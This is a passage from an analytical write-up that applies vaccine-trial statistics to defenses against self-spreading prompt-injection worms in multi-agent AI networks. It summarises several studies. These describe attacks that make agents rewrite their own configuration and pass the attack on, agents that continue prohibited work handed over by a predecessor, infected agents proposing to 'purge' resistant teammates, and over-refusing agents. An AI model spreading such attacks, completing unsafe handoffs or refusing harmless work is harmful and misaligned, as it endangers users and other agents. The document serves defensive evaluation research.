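Here x is 1 for a vaccinated person and 0 for an unvaccinated one, and α is the pressure of infection from outside the group. The parameter β describes how the vaccine changes susceptibility, and γ describes how it changes infectiousness. Negative values mean reductions. At equal exposure, a vaccinated person has e^β times the risk of an unvaccinated person, so the susceptibility effect is 1 − e^β.

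Eck and colleagues first considered a vaccine that has no effect on susceptibility (β = 0) but makes infected people less infectious. For such a vaccine, a measure of personal protection should be zero. Whether the direct effect is zero depends on how the experimenters assign the vaccine.

Two-agent networks show why. Suppose an outside attacker has a 20% chance of compromising each agent, whether or not it is hardened. A compromised unhardened agent then passes the attack to its partner half the time, while a compromised hardened agent never does. An agent with a hardened partner therefore has a 20% risk of being compromised. With an unhardened partner, its risk rises to 28%, because there is an extra 8% chance (80% × 20% × 50%) that it escapes the outside attack but its partner compromises it.

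| How the experimenters assign hardening | Hardened agents compromised | Unhardened agents compromised | Hardening appears to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate coin flip for each agent | 24% | 24% | Make no difference |
| Exactly one agent in each pair | 28% | 20% | Do harm |
| Both agents in a pair or neither | 20% | 28% | Protect |

Experimenters measure an agent's own resistance correctly only when they flip a coin for each agent to decide whether to harden it (Bernoulli randomization). If they harden exactly one agent per pair (block randomization), every hardened agent has an unhardened partner and vice versa. If they harden whole pairs (cluster randomization), every agent has a partner with the same status as its own. Eck and colleagues proved that the same pattern holds in their model for groups of any size. In larger groups, block randomization still leaves hardened agents with fewer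 hardened neighbours than unhardened agents have, as hardening exactly one agent does in the office team.

The comparison can have the wrong sign even when the defense works. Suppose hardening in the example also cuts an agent's risk at every exposure by 10%. With one hardened agent per pair, the attack then compromises 25.4% of hardened agents and 20% of unhardened ones. If a separate coin flip decides whether each agent is hardened, the direct effect is 9.6%, close to the true 10%.

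Eck and colleagues simulated trials in groups averaging four people to find out when this happens. Under block randomization, the direct effect had the wrong sign when the vaccine changed susceptibility and infectiousness in the same direction and changed infectiousness more. Longer follow-up made this more common. Under cluster randomization, the sign could be wrong when the vaccine changed the two in opposite directions. Assigning each person independently always gave the right sign. When the vaccine didn't affect susceptibility, the error was close to zero if infected people hardly transmitted at all, or transmitted so readily that even vaccinated people remained highly infectious.

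Some defenses for agents probably act mainly on onward transmission, such as prompting an agent never to forward instructions it finds in documents. If evaluators tested this defense by giving it to exactly half the agents in each small network, they might reject a useful defense because it appeared to endanger the agents that had it.

Separate draws are the simplest remedy. Evaluators who need a fixed number of hardened agents can instead reweight the results to compare hardened and unhardened agents under the same mix of hardened neighbours. Eck and colleagues also suggest fitting a transmission model to the data and estimating β directly. Their model leaves out recovery, delays before a person becomes infectious, and uneven contact within groups. They expect the same problem in richer models but did not prove it. Agent networks can have all of these features, especially uneven contact,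 because an orchestrator may exchange messages with every agent while a records agent receives them from only one.

### Measuring the parts in agents

Evaluators of agents can measure susceptibility more directly than most vaccine researchers, because they can expose an agent deliberately and then start again with a fresh copy. They can save an agent's state just before it reads a malicious message, then run hardened and unhardened versions from that point. Both versions receive the same message in the same circumstances, so the ratio of their compromise rates over many runs and messages gives the susceptibility effect.

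The equivalent in a complete network is to log each time malicious content enters an agent's context. A message that a filter removes beforehand does not count as an exposure for that agent. An agent may pass on an attacker's goal in new words, and a search for the original text would miss that exposure.

Infectiousness is harder to measure fairly, because an agent has to be compromised before it can transmit anything. Suppose evaluators try 100 attacks, of which 20 are strong and 80 are weak. All 100 compromise unhardened agents, but only the strong ones compromise hardened agents. Once an agent is compromised, strong attacks spread to the next agent 60% of the time and weak ones 20% of the time, whether or not the agent is hardened. Hardened agents would then transmit 60% of the attacks that compromised them, and unhardened agents 28%. Hardening would appear to more than double infectiousness,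 even though all it did was block the weak attacks.

Evaluators can avoid this bias by placing hardened and unhardened agents in the same compromised state, letting each write its next message, and giving those messages to identical recipients. Doing this with both hardened and unhardened recipients lets them estimate all four transmission probabilities. However, an agent placed in a compromised state may not act like one that an attacker persuaded.

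### Attacks carried in shared documents

*Share-Borne AI Virus* reports one of the few experiments that separate exposure from adoption inside working networks. The researchers simulated 36 groups of 3 to 12 people, half in workplace settings such as customer support and half in personal ones such as planning social gatherings. They ran each group twice with each of four models. Each person had an assistant with a private memory. The assistants could not message one another, but they read and wrote documents that their users exchanged. At the start, one document carried an attack. An assistant counted as infected if its memory kept the attacker's goal.

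For each document an uninfected assistant read, the researchers checked whether the document carried the attack (an encounter) and whether the assistant then adopted the attack's goal (a conversion). Depending on the model, 18% to 55% of these readings were encounters. Conversion after an encounter was much more likely than an encounter itself.

| Model | Conversion per encounter | Continuation per hop | Assistants infected by the end |
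|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69% | 71% | 38% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 76% | 84% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 93% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 98% | 98% |

A hop is the spread of the attack from one assistant to the next in a chain. Continuation is the estimated probability that a chain that has made one hop will make another. When continuation is 71%, about half of the surviving chains end every two hops. The estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro relies on a correction, applied to 65 of its 69 runs, for chains that the end of the simulation may have cut short. Continuation depends on what an infected assistant writes, who reads it and whether any of those readers adopt the goal, so it isn't a property of a single agent.

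Based on the last column, a Luna assistant's risk of infection was 61% lower than a DeepSeek assistant's (1 − 38/98), but its risk at each encounter was only 31% lower. Much of the remaining gap reflects differences in exposure, which depended on what infected assistants wrote. Infected GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro assistants reproduced the attacker's goal in 83% to 86% of their new documents, while infected Luna and Kimi-K2.6 assistants did so about half as often. Infected assistants of all four models almost always kept the goal in memory for as long as the researchers followed them, up to 15 time steps, so forgetting does not explain the difference.

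Luna assistants were therefore safer partly because the assistants around them were also Luna. A Luna assistant working among DeepSeek assistants would probably encounter more infected documents, and its risk could be well above 38% even if its own resistance stayed the same.

In the larger simulations, most of the assistants that stayed uninfected had no recorded exposure to an infected document. The researchers ran each model on three groups of 30 people, and 42 of the 360 assistants were never infected. Of those 42, 25 had never read a document that the researchers' automated judge had labelled infected, although 8 of the 25 had read documents that the judge did not check. The other 17, including 15 Luna assistants, had read at least one infected document without adopting the goal.

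An assistant's position in the network had more effect on when it became infected than on whether it resisted. Assistants whose documents had many readers tended to become infected earlier, but they also got earlier and more frequent turns. Among assistants with at least five turns, the final infection rate was 93% for those with many readers and 92% for the others.

Some assistants also adopted the attacker's goal without being able to pass it on. In the main experiment, 98% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro assistants kept the goal, but only 71% also kept enough of the accompanying instructions to spread it. Another test used a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and removed the outside service that otherwise restored the attack in new documents. In that test, 21% of assistants kept both the goal and enough instructions to spread it. The main obstacle was that assistants with the attack in memory often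 left it out of the documents they wrote. They omitted it from 32% of documents at the first hop and about 65% at the second and third, although the later figures come from few documents.

The conversion rates do not cleanly rank the four models, because the researchers developed a separate attack for each one and the models therefore did not face the same dose. The attacker's goal also mattered. When the researchers replaced the mixed goals, many of them harmless preferences, with security-critical ones, the share of runs in which the original document infected at least one assistant fell from 80% to 56% for Luna and from 78% to 64% for Kimi-K2.6.

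### An unsafe task handed to another agent

Experimenters can also remove differences in exposure by giving every agent the same unsafe material. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) does this with RogueHandoff-20, a set of 20 scenarios involving work such as incident response, refunds and medical communication. The experiment tests whether an agent will continue unsafe work that another agent appears to have started, which is not prompt injection in the usual sense.

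Wu and colleagues tested each model on three versions of every scenario. In the normal version, the model received a legitimate task. In the direct version, a user asked for something prohibited. In the handoff version, the model received the record of an unfinished task in which a predecessor had accepted the same prohibited request, along with an instruction to continue. They counted harm only when the tested model itself carried out the prohibited action, which they checked against a log the model could not alter.

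| Model | Harm on normal task | Harm after direct request | Harm after handoff | Scenarios with harm only after handoff | Scenarios with harm only after direct request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% | 9 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% | 7 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% | 7 | 0 |

Each version uses the same scenarios, so differences in task difficulty cannot explain the rise after a handoff. The last two columns show how consistent the rise was. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, all nine scenarios whose outcome changed did so in the same direction. If the direction were random, a split this uneven would occur about 0.4% of the time. The evidence is also fairly strong for GLM-5.3 (1.6%), weaker for GLM-5.3-Flash (7%) and absent for Qwen3.8-27B, which complied with so many direct requests that its rate had little room to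 rise.

Results on the normal tasks show almost nothing about susceptibility. All four models look safe on these tasks, yet their harm rates after a handoff range from 40% to 95%. The normal tasks also give an imprecise estimate of how often models cause harm unprompted, because zero harmful outcomes in 20 tasks is compatible with a true rate as high as 13.9%.

The difference between models also depends on the kind of exposure. GLM-5.3-Flash had an 89% lower risk of harm than Qwen3.8-27B after a direct request but only a 58% lower risk after a handoff. A susceptibility effect measured with one kind of malicious content may therefore not apply to another, so evaluators should report which kind they used.

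Absence of harm can also be mistaken for resistance. In a follow-up, Wu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash only about the first quarter, half or three quarters of each record. The model did no harm in any of the 60 runs, but it didn't complete any task safely either. 22 runs timed out and the other 38 ended without a resolution. The model had stalled, which is different from recognizing unsafe work and correcting it.

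These results support only the narrow conclusion that models which rarely cause harm on ordinary tasks can be highly susceptible to unsafe work handed to them. Wu and colleagues ran each version of each scenario once, so they could not separate small effects from random variation. They generated the records with a model modified to refuse less and presented them to the tested model as its own earlier work, which might carry more authority than a message from another agent. The experiment included only one handoff and no hardened agents, so it provides no estimate of infectiousness. Their separate audit of links between test runs did not test whether an attack would spread along those links.

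### Leaky and all-or-none protection

A susceptibility effect describes one exposure, but an agent in a compromised network may face the same attack many times. Epidemiologists distinguish two kinds of imperfect vaccine protection. Leaky protection reduces the risk at every exposure without eliminating it. All-or-none protection makes some people immune and leaves the rest as vulnerable as before.

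Suppose an unhardened agent has a 50% risk at each exposure and hardening is 80% effective. If the protection is leaky, every hardened agent has a 10% risk each time. If it is all-or-none, 80% of hardened agents have no risk and 20% have the full 50%.

| Exposures | Unhardened agents compromised | Hardened, leaky | Hardened, all-or-none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 65% | 20% |

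Leaky and all-or-none hardening look the same in a test with one exposure. After ten exposures, leaky hardening reduces the risk of compromise by only 35%, while all-or-none hardening still reduces it by 80%. A leaky defense will therefore seem to weaken when an agent moves to a more heavily attacked network, even if the agent hasn't changed.

Leaky protection may explain the two results for the whooping cough vaccine. A child who lives with a sick sibling is exposed repeatedly. If the vaccine lowers the risk at each moment by a fixed proportion, the household data imply a reduction of about 81%, close to the 85% in the whole trial. The calculation compares the logarithms of the shares of children who escaped infection, 54 of 83 with the vaccine and 17 of 160 without it. The calculation does not rule out other causes, and Halloran and colleagues mention possible biological ones.

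For a language model, the protected or unprotected units are usually attack scenarios. A model might resist every attempt in some scenarios and have a moderate chance of failing in others. Comparing attack success rates for different numbers of attempts can partly test for this variation. If every attempt has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If the model always fails on the first attempt in some scenarios and never fails in the rest, more attempts don't change the success rate.

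Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports such rates on a Gray Swan benchmark with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that were chosen because they worked against several models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for that older model on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, including some for a longer series of attempts.

| Model | Success in 1 attempt | Number of attempts | Expected success if attempts are independent | Reported success |
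|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |

Every reported rate for repeated attempts is below the figure for independent attempts and far above the single-attempt rate, so neither simple pattern fits. For Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, the shortfall is small enough that rounding matters. Opus 5's reported single-attempt rate of 0.2% could be anything from 0.15% to 0.25%, which would give between 2.2% and 3.7% after 15 independent attempts. The same calculation for Opus 4.8 gives 6.5% to 7.9%. Rounding can explain at most about three quarters of the gap for Opus 5 and two fifths for Opus 4.8. Chance also matters, because if each of the 1,130 attacks ran once, a rate of 0.2% would represent only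 two successes.

Differences between scenarios can produce the rest of the shortfall. Suppose all successes against Opus 5 came from one of the 28 scenarios, where each attempt had a 5.6% chance of success, and the other 27 were completely safe. The average success rate across scenarios would be 0.2% for a single attempt and 2.1% after 15 attempts. For Opus 4.8, three vulnerable scenarios with a 4.7% chance per attempt would give averages of 0.5% and 5.5%. Many other patterns would also fit, but these examples show that protection can be very uneven even when the shortfall is modest.

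The longer series for Opus 4.5 is more informative, because rounding cannot explain the difference between 99% and 63%. If 37% of cases were immune and each attempt on the rest had a 7.5% chance of success, the rates would be 4.7%, 34% and 63%, almost exactly what The Decoder reports. The gap for GPT-5.6 Sol is also too large for rounding to explain. However, Anthropic tested its own models without added safeguards and other companies' models through their public services, which may include safeguards, so Sol's figures may reflect those safeguards as well as the model.

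A second test in the system card, on coding tasks, shows directly that success rates differ between scenarios. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Against Opus 4.8 with extended reasoning and no added safeguards, 7.03% of attempts succeeded. If that rate had applied in every scenario, practically all of them would have had at least one success, but 17 had none. Against Opus 5 in the same setting, 0.56% of attempts succeeded. At a uniform rate, about 27 scenarios would have had at least one success, but only 13 did.

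Attempt counts alone cannot show whether results vary because the model responds differently to the same attack or because the attacks differ. Fifteen attempts may be fifteen different attacks, each of which always works or never does, and the chance of at least one success would still rise with each new attack. Evaluators can distinguish the two explanations by running each attack many times against fresh copies of the same agent and publishing the results by attack and scenario. If the same attack sometimes works and sometimes fails, a network that delivers it to an agent ten times gives the attacker ten chances, whereas repeating an attack whose result never varies gains the attacker nothing.

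## How hardened agents protect unhardened ones

The indirect effect measures how much hardened agents protect their unhardened neighbours, but not how. Suppose the developers of the office team harden only the mail agent, and the email with the fraudulent payment instruction arrives. The mail agent may ignore the instruction and pass nothing on (blocking). It may accept the instruction but leave it out of its next message, or word it so vaguely that the coordinator doesn't act on it (weaker transmission). Or it may warn the coordinator that the instruction is fraudulent or, if another agent has already accepted it, persuade that agent to drop it (warning and repair).

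Blocking and weaker transmission help only with attacks that would have passed through the hardened agent. If the attacker also writes to the coordinator directly, the mail agent's resistance doesn't stop that message. A warning could still help, because it changes how the coordinator responds to the request, whatever its source. Blocking follows from the susceptibility effect and weaker transmission from the infectiousness effect. Neither effect covers warnings, which can come from agents that were never compromised.

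Evaluators can measure how much warnings contribute by running the same partly hardened networks twice, once normally and once with each warning replaced by a neutral message of similar length. Suppose an attack compromises 50% of agents in networks with no hardening. In partly hardened networks, it compromises 32% of unhardened agents without warnings and 25% with them. Warnings then account for 7 of the 25 percentage points of indirect protection. For the other 18 points, evaluators can use message logs to count how often hardened agents resisted the attack and how often they accepted it without passing it on.

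### How much hardening stops an outbreak

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of other agents that each compromised agent compromises while almost all the others are still unaffected. An attack can keep growing if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1. R₀ is the value of R when no agents are hardened. If a compromised agent contacts k others and each contact succeeds with probability p, then R₀ = k × p.

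Suppose developers harden a randomly chosen fraction c of the agents, and hardening lowers the risk at each exposure by a fraction e, which is the susceptibility effect. A contact reaches an unhardened agent with probability 1 − c and succeeds with probability p. It reaches a hardened agent with probability c and succeeds with probability p(1 − e). The average chance of success is p(1 − c) + pc(1 − e), which simplifies to p(1 − ce), so:

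R = R₀(1 − ce)

Setting R to 1 gives the critical coverage, the share of agents that developers must harden to stop the attack from growing:

c* = (1 − 1/R₀) / e

With 80% protection per exposure, the two R₀ values projected in *AgentWorm*, for agents that use the models Kimi-K2.5 and Minimax-M2.5 respectively, give these critical coverages:

- R₀ = 2.0: (1 − 1/2.0) / 0.8 = 62.5%
- R₀ = 4.2: (1 − 1/4.2) / 0.8 = 95%

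A result above 100% means the defense is too weak to stop the attack even if every agent has it. At an R₀ of 4.2, this happens whenever e is below 76%.

If hardened agents that become compromised also transmit the attack less often, by a fraction f, then e in the formula becomes 1 − (1 − e)(1 − f). With e = 0.8 and f = 0.5, this gives 0.9, and the critical coverage for an R₀ of 4.2 falls from 95% to 85%. A defense that only reduces transmission (e = 0, f = 0.8) has the same critical coverage as one that only reduces susceptibility (e = 0.8, f = 0), although it does not protect the hardened agent itself. Warnings and repair need extra terms because they lower p for unhardened agents or shorten the time a compromised agent spends spreading the attack.

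Unhardened agents also benefit below the critical coverage. In a standard epidemic model of a large, evenly mixed network, each compromised agent spreads the attack for a while and then stops for good. If Z is the share of all agents that the attack eventually compromises, an unhardened agent escapes with probability exp(−R₀Z) and a hardened one with probability exp(−R₀(1 − e)Z). Solving for Z with R₀ = 2 and e = 0.8 gives:

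| Coverage | Unhardened agents compromised | Hardened agents compromised | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | – | – |
| 25% | 67% | 20% | 16% |
| 50% | 36% | 8% | 55% |
| 60% | 9% | 2% | 88% |
| 62.5% or more | Near 0% | Near 0% | Near 100% |

Doubling coverage from 25% to 50% more than triples the indirect effect. Evaluators who tested only 25% coverage would find little indirect protection and might wrongly conclude that hardening protects only the hardened agents.

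### The assumptions behind the AgentWorm figures

The attack in *AgentWorm* targets OpenClaw, an open-source platform for personal agents that run continuously. A message, web page or add-on leads an agent to write the attack into its own configuration file. The agent then runs the attacker's commands at each restart and sends the attack to other agents it meets. The researchers ran 2,250 trials across five models and counted the attack as successful only if the target stored it, ran its commands and passed it on. The attack succeeded in 40% of trials with Kimi-K2.5 and 84% with Minimax-M2.5.

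The five contacts per cycle behind the projected values of R₀ are an assumption, and other reasonable choices lead to very different critical coverages, again with e = 0.8:

| Assumption | Kimi-K2.5: R₀ | Critical coverage | Minimax-M2.5: R₀ | Critical coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As projected | 2.0 | 62.5% | 4.2 | 95% |
| Two contacts per cycle instead of five | 0.8 | None needed | 1.7 | 51% |
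| One attempt per contact instead of up to three | 1.1 | 11% | 3.1 | 85% |
| Counting agents that pass the attack on without running the commands | 2.75 | 80% | 4.75 | 99% |
| Counting the whole time an agent stays infected | 21 | Over 100% | 32 | Over 100% |

The fourth row matters because an agent can spread an attack without doing any other harm. *AgentWorm* calls such agents "asymptomatic carriers". Kimi-K2.5 agents ran the attacker's commands in 48% of trials but passed the attack on in 55%. When the researchers blocked shell commands, the overall success rate fell to zero across the four models they tested, but targets still passed the attack on in 70% of trials, down from 76%. Blocking commands therefore protects an agent's owner but does little to protect other agents.

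The last row uses the R₀ that *AgentWorm* calculates assuming owners clean up 5% of infected agents per cycle. At that rate, an infected agent has many cycles to spread the attack. In this model, the critical coverage of 62.5% for Kimi-K2.5 holds only if owners clean up about 42% of infected agents per cycle, and the 95% for Minimax-M2.5 holds only if they clean up about 32%.

An early experiment shows that an attack can spread further when agents stay infected longer. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) simulated towns of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs, so an infected agent could infect at most one other per turn. The attack still reached all 10 agents by turn 4.7 on average, and all 20 agents of a larger town by turn 6.3, because infected agents kept spreading it. The injected text included a line that made the model rate it as an important memory. Without that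 line, agents stopped recalling the attack and it died out after about three turns.

Real defenses may also be less than 80% effective. *AgentWorm* tested protective prompts taken from public OpenClaw templates and security guides. The attack succeeded in 65% of trials without such a prompt, 55% with general advice to be careful, 53% with an added rule to treat outside content as data, and 37% with a further rule against changing configuration files at others' request. The strongest prompt cut the success rate by 43% in relative terms. With five contacts per cycle, giving it to every agent would lower R from 3.25 to 1.85, so the attack would still grow. The 43% reflects lower susceptibility and some of the reduction in transmission, because a trial counted as a success only if the target passed the attack on.

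### Who talks to whom

The formula assumes that any agent is equally likely to contact any other. If a company hardens every agent in one department and none in another, and the departments never communicate, the unhardened department keeps its original R₀ no matter what share of the company's agents is hardened.

The effect of hardening also depends on how connected the hardened agents are. Suppose a network has 10 orchestrators with 23 contacts each and 90 specialists with 3 contacts each. The average is five, as in *AgentWorm*, but orchestrators are more likely to receive the attack and can pass it to more agents. If agents are contacted in proportion to their number of contacts, R₀ is p times the sum of the squared contact numbers divided by the sum of the contact numbers. With p = 40%, R₀ is 4.9, compared with 2.0 if every agent had five contacts. Hardening 10 random agents with 80%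 protection lowers it to about 4.5, while hardening the 10 orchestrators lowers it to 1.5.

Lee and Tiwari also tested chains, in which each agent handed its work to the next. When agents saw only messages from the agents before them, one agent that did not take up the attack was enough to stop it, so a hardened agent in such a chain protects all the agents after it but not those before it. With this restriction, attack success was about 20% lower than when all agents shared the full message history.

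Even when R is below 1, an outbreak can compromise most of a small network. In a large network, one compromised agent leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) compromised agents, including itself. At R = 0.8, that is five agents, which would be negligible among the 40,000 in the *AgentWorm* projection but most of a team of seven. Evaluators of small teams should therefore count compromised agents directly at several levels of coverage and treat the critical coverage as a rough guide.

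Evidence from a real network suggests that R can be much lower than in these projections. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched posts up to March 2026 on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found several attempts to start self-spreading ideas. In the most prominent case, seven accounts that appeared to be bots under one person's control wrote most of the posts. Some other agents followed the instruction to repost, but the reposting stopped soon after the seven accounts stopped posting. The researchers found no clear case of sustained spread from agent to agent. The attempts may have been weak or lost among unrelated posts, so this doesn't show that hardened agents protected the others.

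### Experiments that harden every agent

Most experiments on defenses in agent networks give the defense to every agent or to none. This design can be used to estimate the overall effect at full coverage, which equals the total effect, but not the indirect effect, because the hardened networks contain no unhardened agents.

*Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) used this design in a simulated chemistry laboratory with seven agents. After the agents had begun a legitimate project, the researchers sent one of them a malicious instruction that would lead to an explosion. The first recipient was never the project manager or the agent that operated the robot. A run counted as safe if no agent ordered the dangerous mixture, even if the instruction had compromised several agents.

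The researchers tested two kinds of defense, a safety instruction in each agent's prompt and what they called a vaccine, a false memory of having safely handled an unrelated malicious message. The passive version of each defense encouraged the agent to resist, and the active version also encouraged it to alert other agents. In a separate test, the researchers measured how often agents followed harmless but unusual instructions. The table gives averages over five OpenAI models from 2024.

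| Defense given to all seven agents | Safe runs | Harmless instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instruction | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instruction | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

Active vaccines cut the share of runs with an explosion from 23.3% to 10.0%, an overall effect of 57%, compared with 29% for passive vaccines. The difference might come from warnings, but the evidence is weak. Each average covers 180 runs, and chance would produce a gap this large about 6% of the time even if the runs were independent. All of the improvement over passive vaccines came from two models. GPT-4o mini went from 50.0% safe runs with passive vaccines to 86.1% with active ones, and the May 2024 version of GPT-4o went from 77.8% to 97.2%. The other three models did slightly to moderately worse with active vaccines.

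The active and passive vaccines also described different incidents, and the active one included the thought that a colleague might have been hijacked. Agents with this memory may have become more suspicious themselves, which would reduce explosions even without warnings. Withholding the warnings while keeping the vaccine would test this.

Papadopoulos and colleagues provide better evidence on transmission. In one of their experiments, an infected agent met a fresh agent for a conversation of up to ten turns each. The researchers then erased the conversation from the agents' context, so the attack survived only in files. Newly infected agents then met other fresh agents. When the attack failed to spread, the researchers recorded whether the infected agent had failed to pass it on or the other agent had not taken it up.

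| Where the infected agent kept the attack | Share of infected agents | Attack spread | Infected agent failed to pass it on | Other agent did not take it up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In its standing instructions | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| In another file | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Agents that kept the attack outside their standing instructions spread it 69% less often, mainly because they overlooked it or did not act on it in the next session. The agents chose where to keep the attack, so other differences between them may have contributed. Still, this suggests that preventing agents from editing their own standing instructions would reduce transmission even if it did not prevent infection. Giving agents coding tasks also reduced spread, mainly because infected agents focused on their work and forgot to pass the attack on.

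Some agents pass on few attacks because they are less capable. Lee and Tiwari found that when self-copying attacks failed, GPT-4o had ignored the attack in 66% of cases, compared with only 9% for GPT-3.5. In many of the other failed attacks on GPT-3.5, the agent did nothing or copied the attack incorrectly. Once compromised, GPT-4o carried out the attack more reliably than GPT-3.5. Replacing an old model with a more capable one could therefore lower susceptibility but raise infectiousness.

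Resistance also varied by model and attack in the experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues. GPT-5.4 did not adopt an ideology of AI supremacy in the coding team, but in the paired conversations it was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5 to attacks that asked for an action, such as running an unknown script. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted even when the researchers put the attack in its own standing instructions, removing the text and warning its partner.

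In these conversations, every fresh agent received the brief warning that gave near-total immunity, but the first infected agent did not. The comparison with unwarned agents therefore estimates the susceptibility effect, which was close to 100% for the attacks tested. It gives almost no information about infectiousness because so few warned agents became infected. In many conversations, the warned agent also persuaded the infected one to rewrite its instructions and abandon the attack. This is direct evidence of repair, but the researchers do not say how often it happened. Because each conversation had only two agents, the experiment also could not show whether a repaired agent's other contacts became safer.

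### A cure spread by a few agents

*Cowpox* tests a mixed population, with 4 protective agents among 128. The agents talk in random pairs and exchange images from their albums. The attacker alters an image so that agents keep selecting it from their albums and produce harmful output when they see it. When a protective agent detects such output, it creates another altered image that agents select even more readily but that causes no harm. Ordinary agents then pass on this image instead of the attacker's.

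The table gives the range of results across four versions of the attack and two ways of making the cure.

| Outcome | No protective agents | 4 protective agents |
|---|---|---|
| Agents infected at round 50 | 94–99% | 0–3% |
| Highest share infected at one time | 99–100% | 55–78% |
| Agents infected at least once by round 32 | 94–100% | 84–92% |

These figures include the protective agents, but ordinary agents make up 97% of the population, so the results are close to an indirect effect. In one setting, 4 of 128 agents were infected at round 50, compared with 120 of 128 without protection. The indirect effect on current infection was therefore at least 96%, the value if all four were ordinary agents. But by round 32 in the same setting, 116 agents had been infected at least once, compared with all 128 without protection. The indirect effect on ever being infected was only 6% to 10%, depending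 on how many of the 116 were protective agents.

The cure therefore mostly repaired agents after infection. This matters if a compromised agent can do permanent damage, such as sending money or leaking a password, before the cure arrives. With 16 protective agents, the cure began spreading sooner, and the peak share of agents infected at one time fell to about 40%.

Four agents in 128 is a coverage of 3%, so by the threshold formula they would reduce R by only about 3% even if they blocked every attack that reached them. Blocking and weaker transmission therefore can't explain a fall from 94% to 3%, which leaves the cure as the only plausible explanation.

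*Cowpox* reports that its cure can make conversations repetitive and cannot fully restore information lost during an attack. Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, argue that a shared cure suppresses the attack without removing it, because agents keep selecting the same harmless image. In their alternative, each agent simulates its future conversations, checks whether its responses have become unusually uniform, and deletes the image responsible. This reduced the highest share of agents ever infected from over 95% to below 5.47%, while keeping conversations about as varied as in an uninfected network. Because every agent cleans its own album, this result is also an overall effect. Testing the defense on only some agents would show how much they protect the rest.

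### When protection causes harm

An agent that refuses almost everything will pass on few attacks, so a network can look well protected because its agents have stopped cooperating. In the laboratory experiment by Peigné and colleagues, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o had no explosions in 36 runs with either type of safety instruction. But it followed only 26.1% of harmless unusual instructions with the passive type and 16.7% with the active type, compared with 91.7% without a defense. In a mixed network, this would also affect unhardened agents whenever a hardened agent refused their legitimate requests. Evaluators should therefore report task completion for both groups alongside the indirect effect. *Agent-Native Immune System* proposes tracking an "autoimmunity rate", the rate at which a defense intervenes when nothing is wrong.

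Some defenses may help the attacker. *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (2026) found that several defenses made agents more susceptible to indirect prompt injection, apparently by distracting them. In the threshold formula, e would then be negative. If hardening raised the risk at each exposure by 20%, giving it to half the agents would raise R by 10%, and unhardened agents would also be worse off. Defenses may also have made GPT-3.5 more vulnerable in the laboratory experiment, where its safe runs fell from 86.1% without a defense to 72.2% with the passive instruction and 66.7% with the active one. These drops amount to five and seven more explosions in 36 runs, few enough that chance could explain them.

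A warning can also pass on the attack's instructions. In one exchange published by Papadopoulos and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread an attack but told its partner what the attack involved, including installing a modified tool and rewriting the partner's standing instructions. The researchers do not report that any agent was infected this way, and a capable partner would probably understand the message as a warning. A weaker agent might follow the quoted instructions, or store them in a file where another agent finds them without the warning.

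Compromised agents may also turn against those that resist. In the coding team, infected Gemini 3 Flash agents discussed isolating or "purging" teammates that had not adopted the planted idea, and one proposed ignoring or overwriting anything an unresponsive teammate wrote. If its teammates ignore it, a hardened agent can no longer warn or repair them, even if it remains safe itself.

Evaluators can test whether warnings spread an attack by collecting the messages that hardened agents send after detecting it and giving them to unhardened agents that have never encountered it. If any of these agents carry out the injected instruction, the warning has passed the attack on to them. Developers could then change the warnings to name the suspicious source without repeating its instructions, and run the test again.

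## Measuring network-level safeguards as a second treatment

A message filter or permission gateway can protect unhardened agents, just as hardened neighbours can. But it is a separate treatment that developers apply to the whole network. Its protection isn't an indirect effect of hardening, because it can work even if no agent is hardened.

Confusing the two can make hardening look better than it is. In the earlier example of 40 networks, the attack compromised 50% of agents in networks with no hardening and 25% of unhardened agents in partly hardened networks, which is an indirect effect of 50%. Suppose the developers had also installed a filter that prevents 60% of compromises, but only in the partly hardened networks. The 25% would fall to 10%, and the indirect effect would appear to be 80%. With the filter in both sets of networks, the rates would be 20% with no hardening and 10% with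 partial hardening, and the indirect effect would again be 50%.

To separate the two, evaluators have to switch the safeguard on and off independently of hardening.

### Crossing hardening with safeguards

A factorial design tests every combination of two or more treatments. With three levels of hardening (no agents, some agents or all agents) and two settings for a safeguard (off or on), there are six kinds of network. The table extends the 40-network example with invented rates for the four kinds that example did not include.

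| Agents hardened | Compromised, filter off | Compromised, filter on | Reduction in points | Reduction in percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 20% | 30 | 60% |
| Half | 17.5% | 7% | 10.5 | 60% |
| All | 5% | 2% | 3 | 60% |

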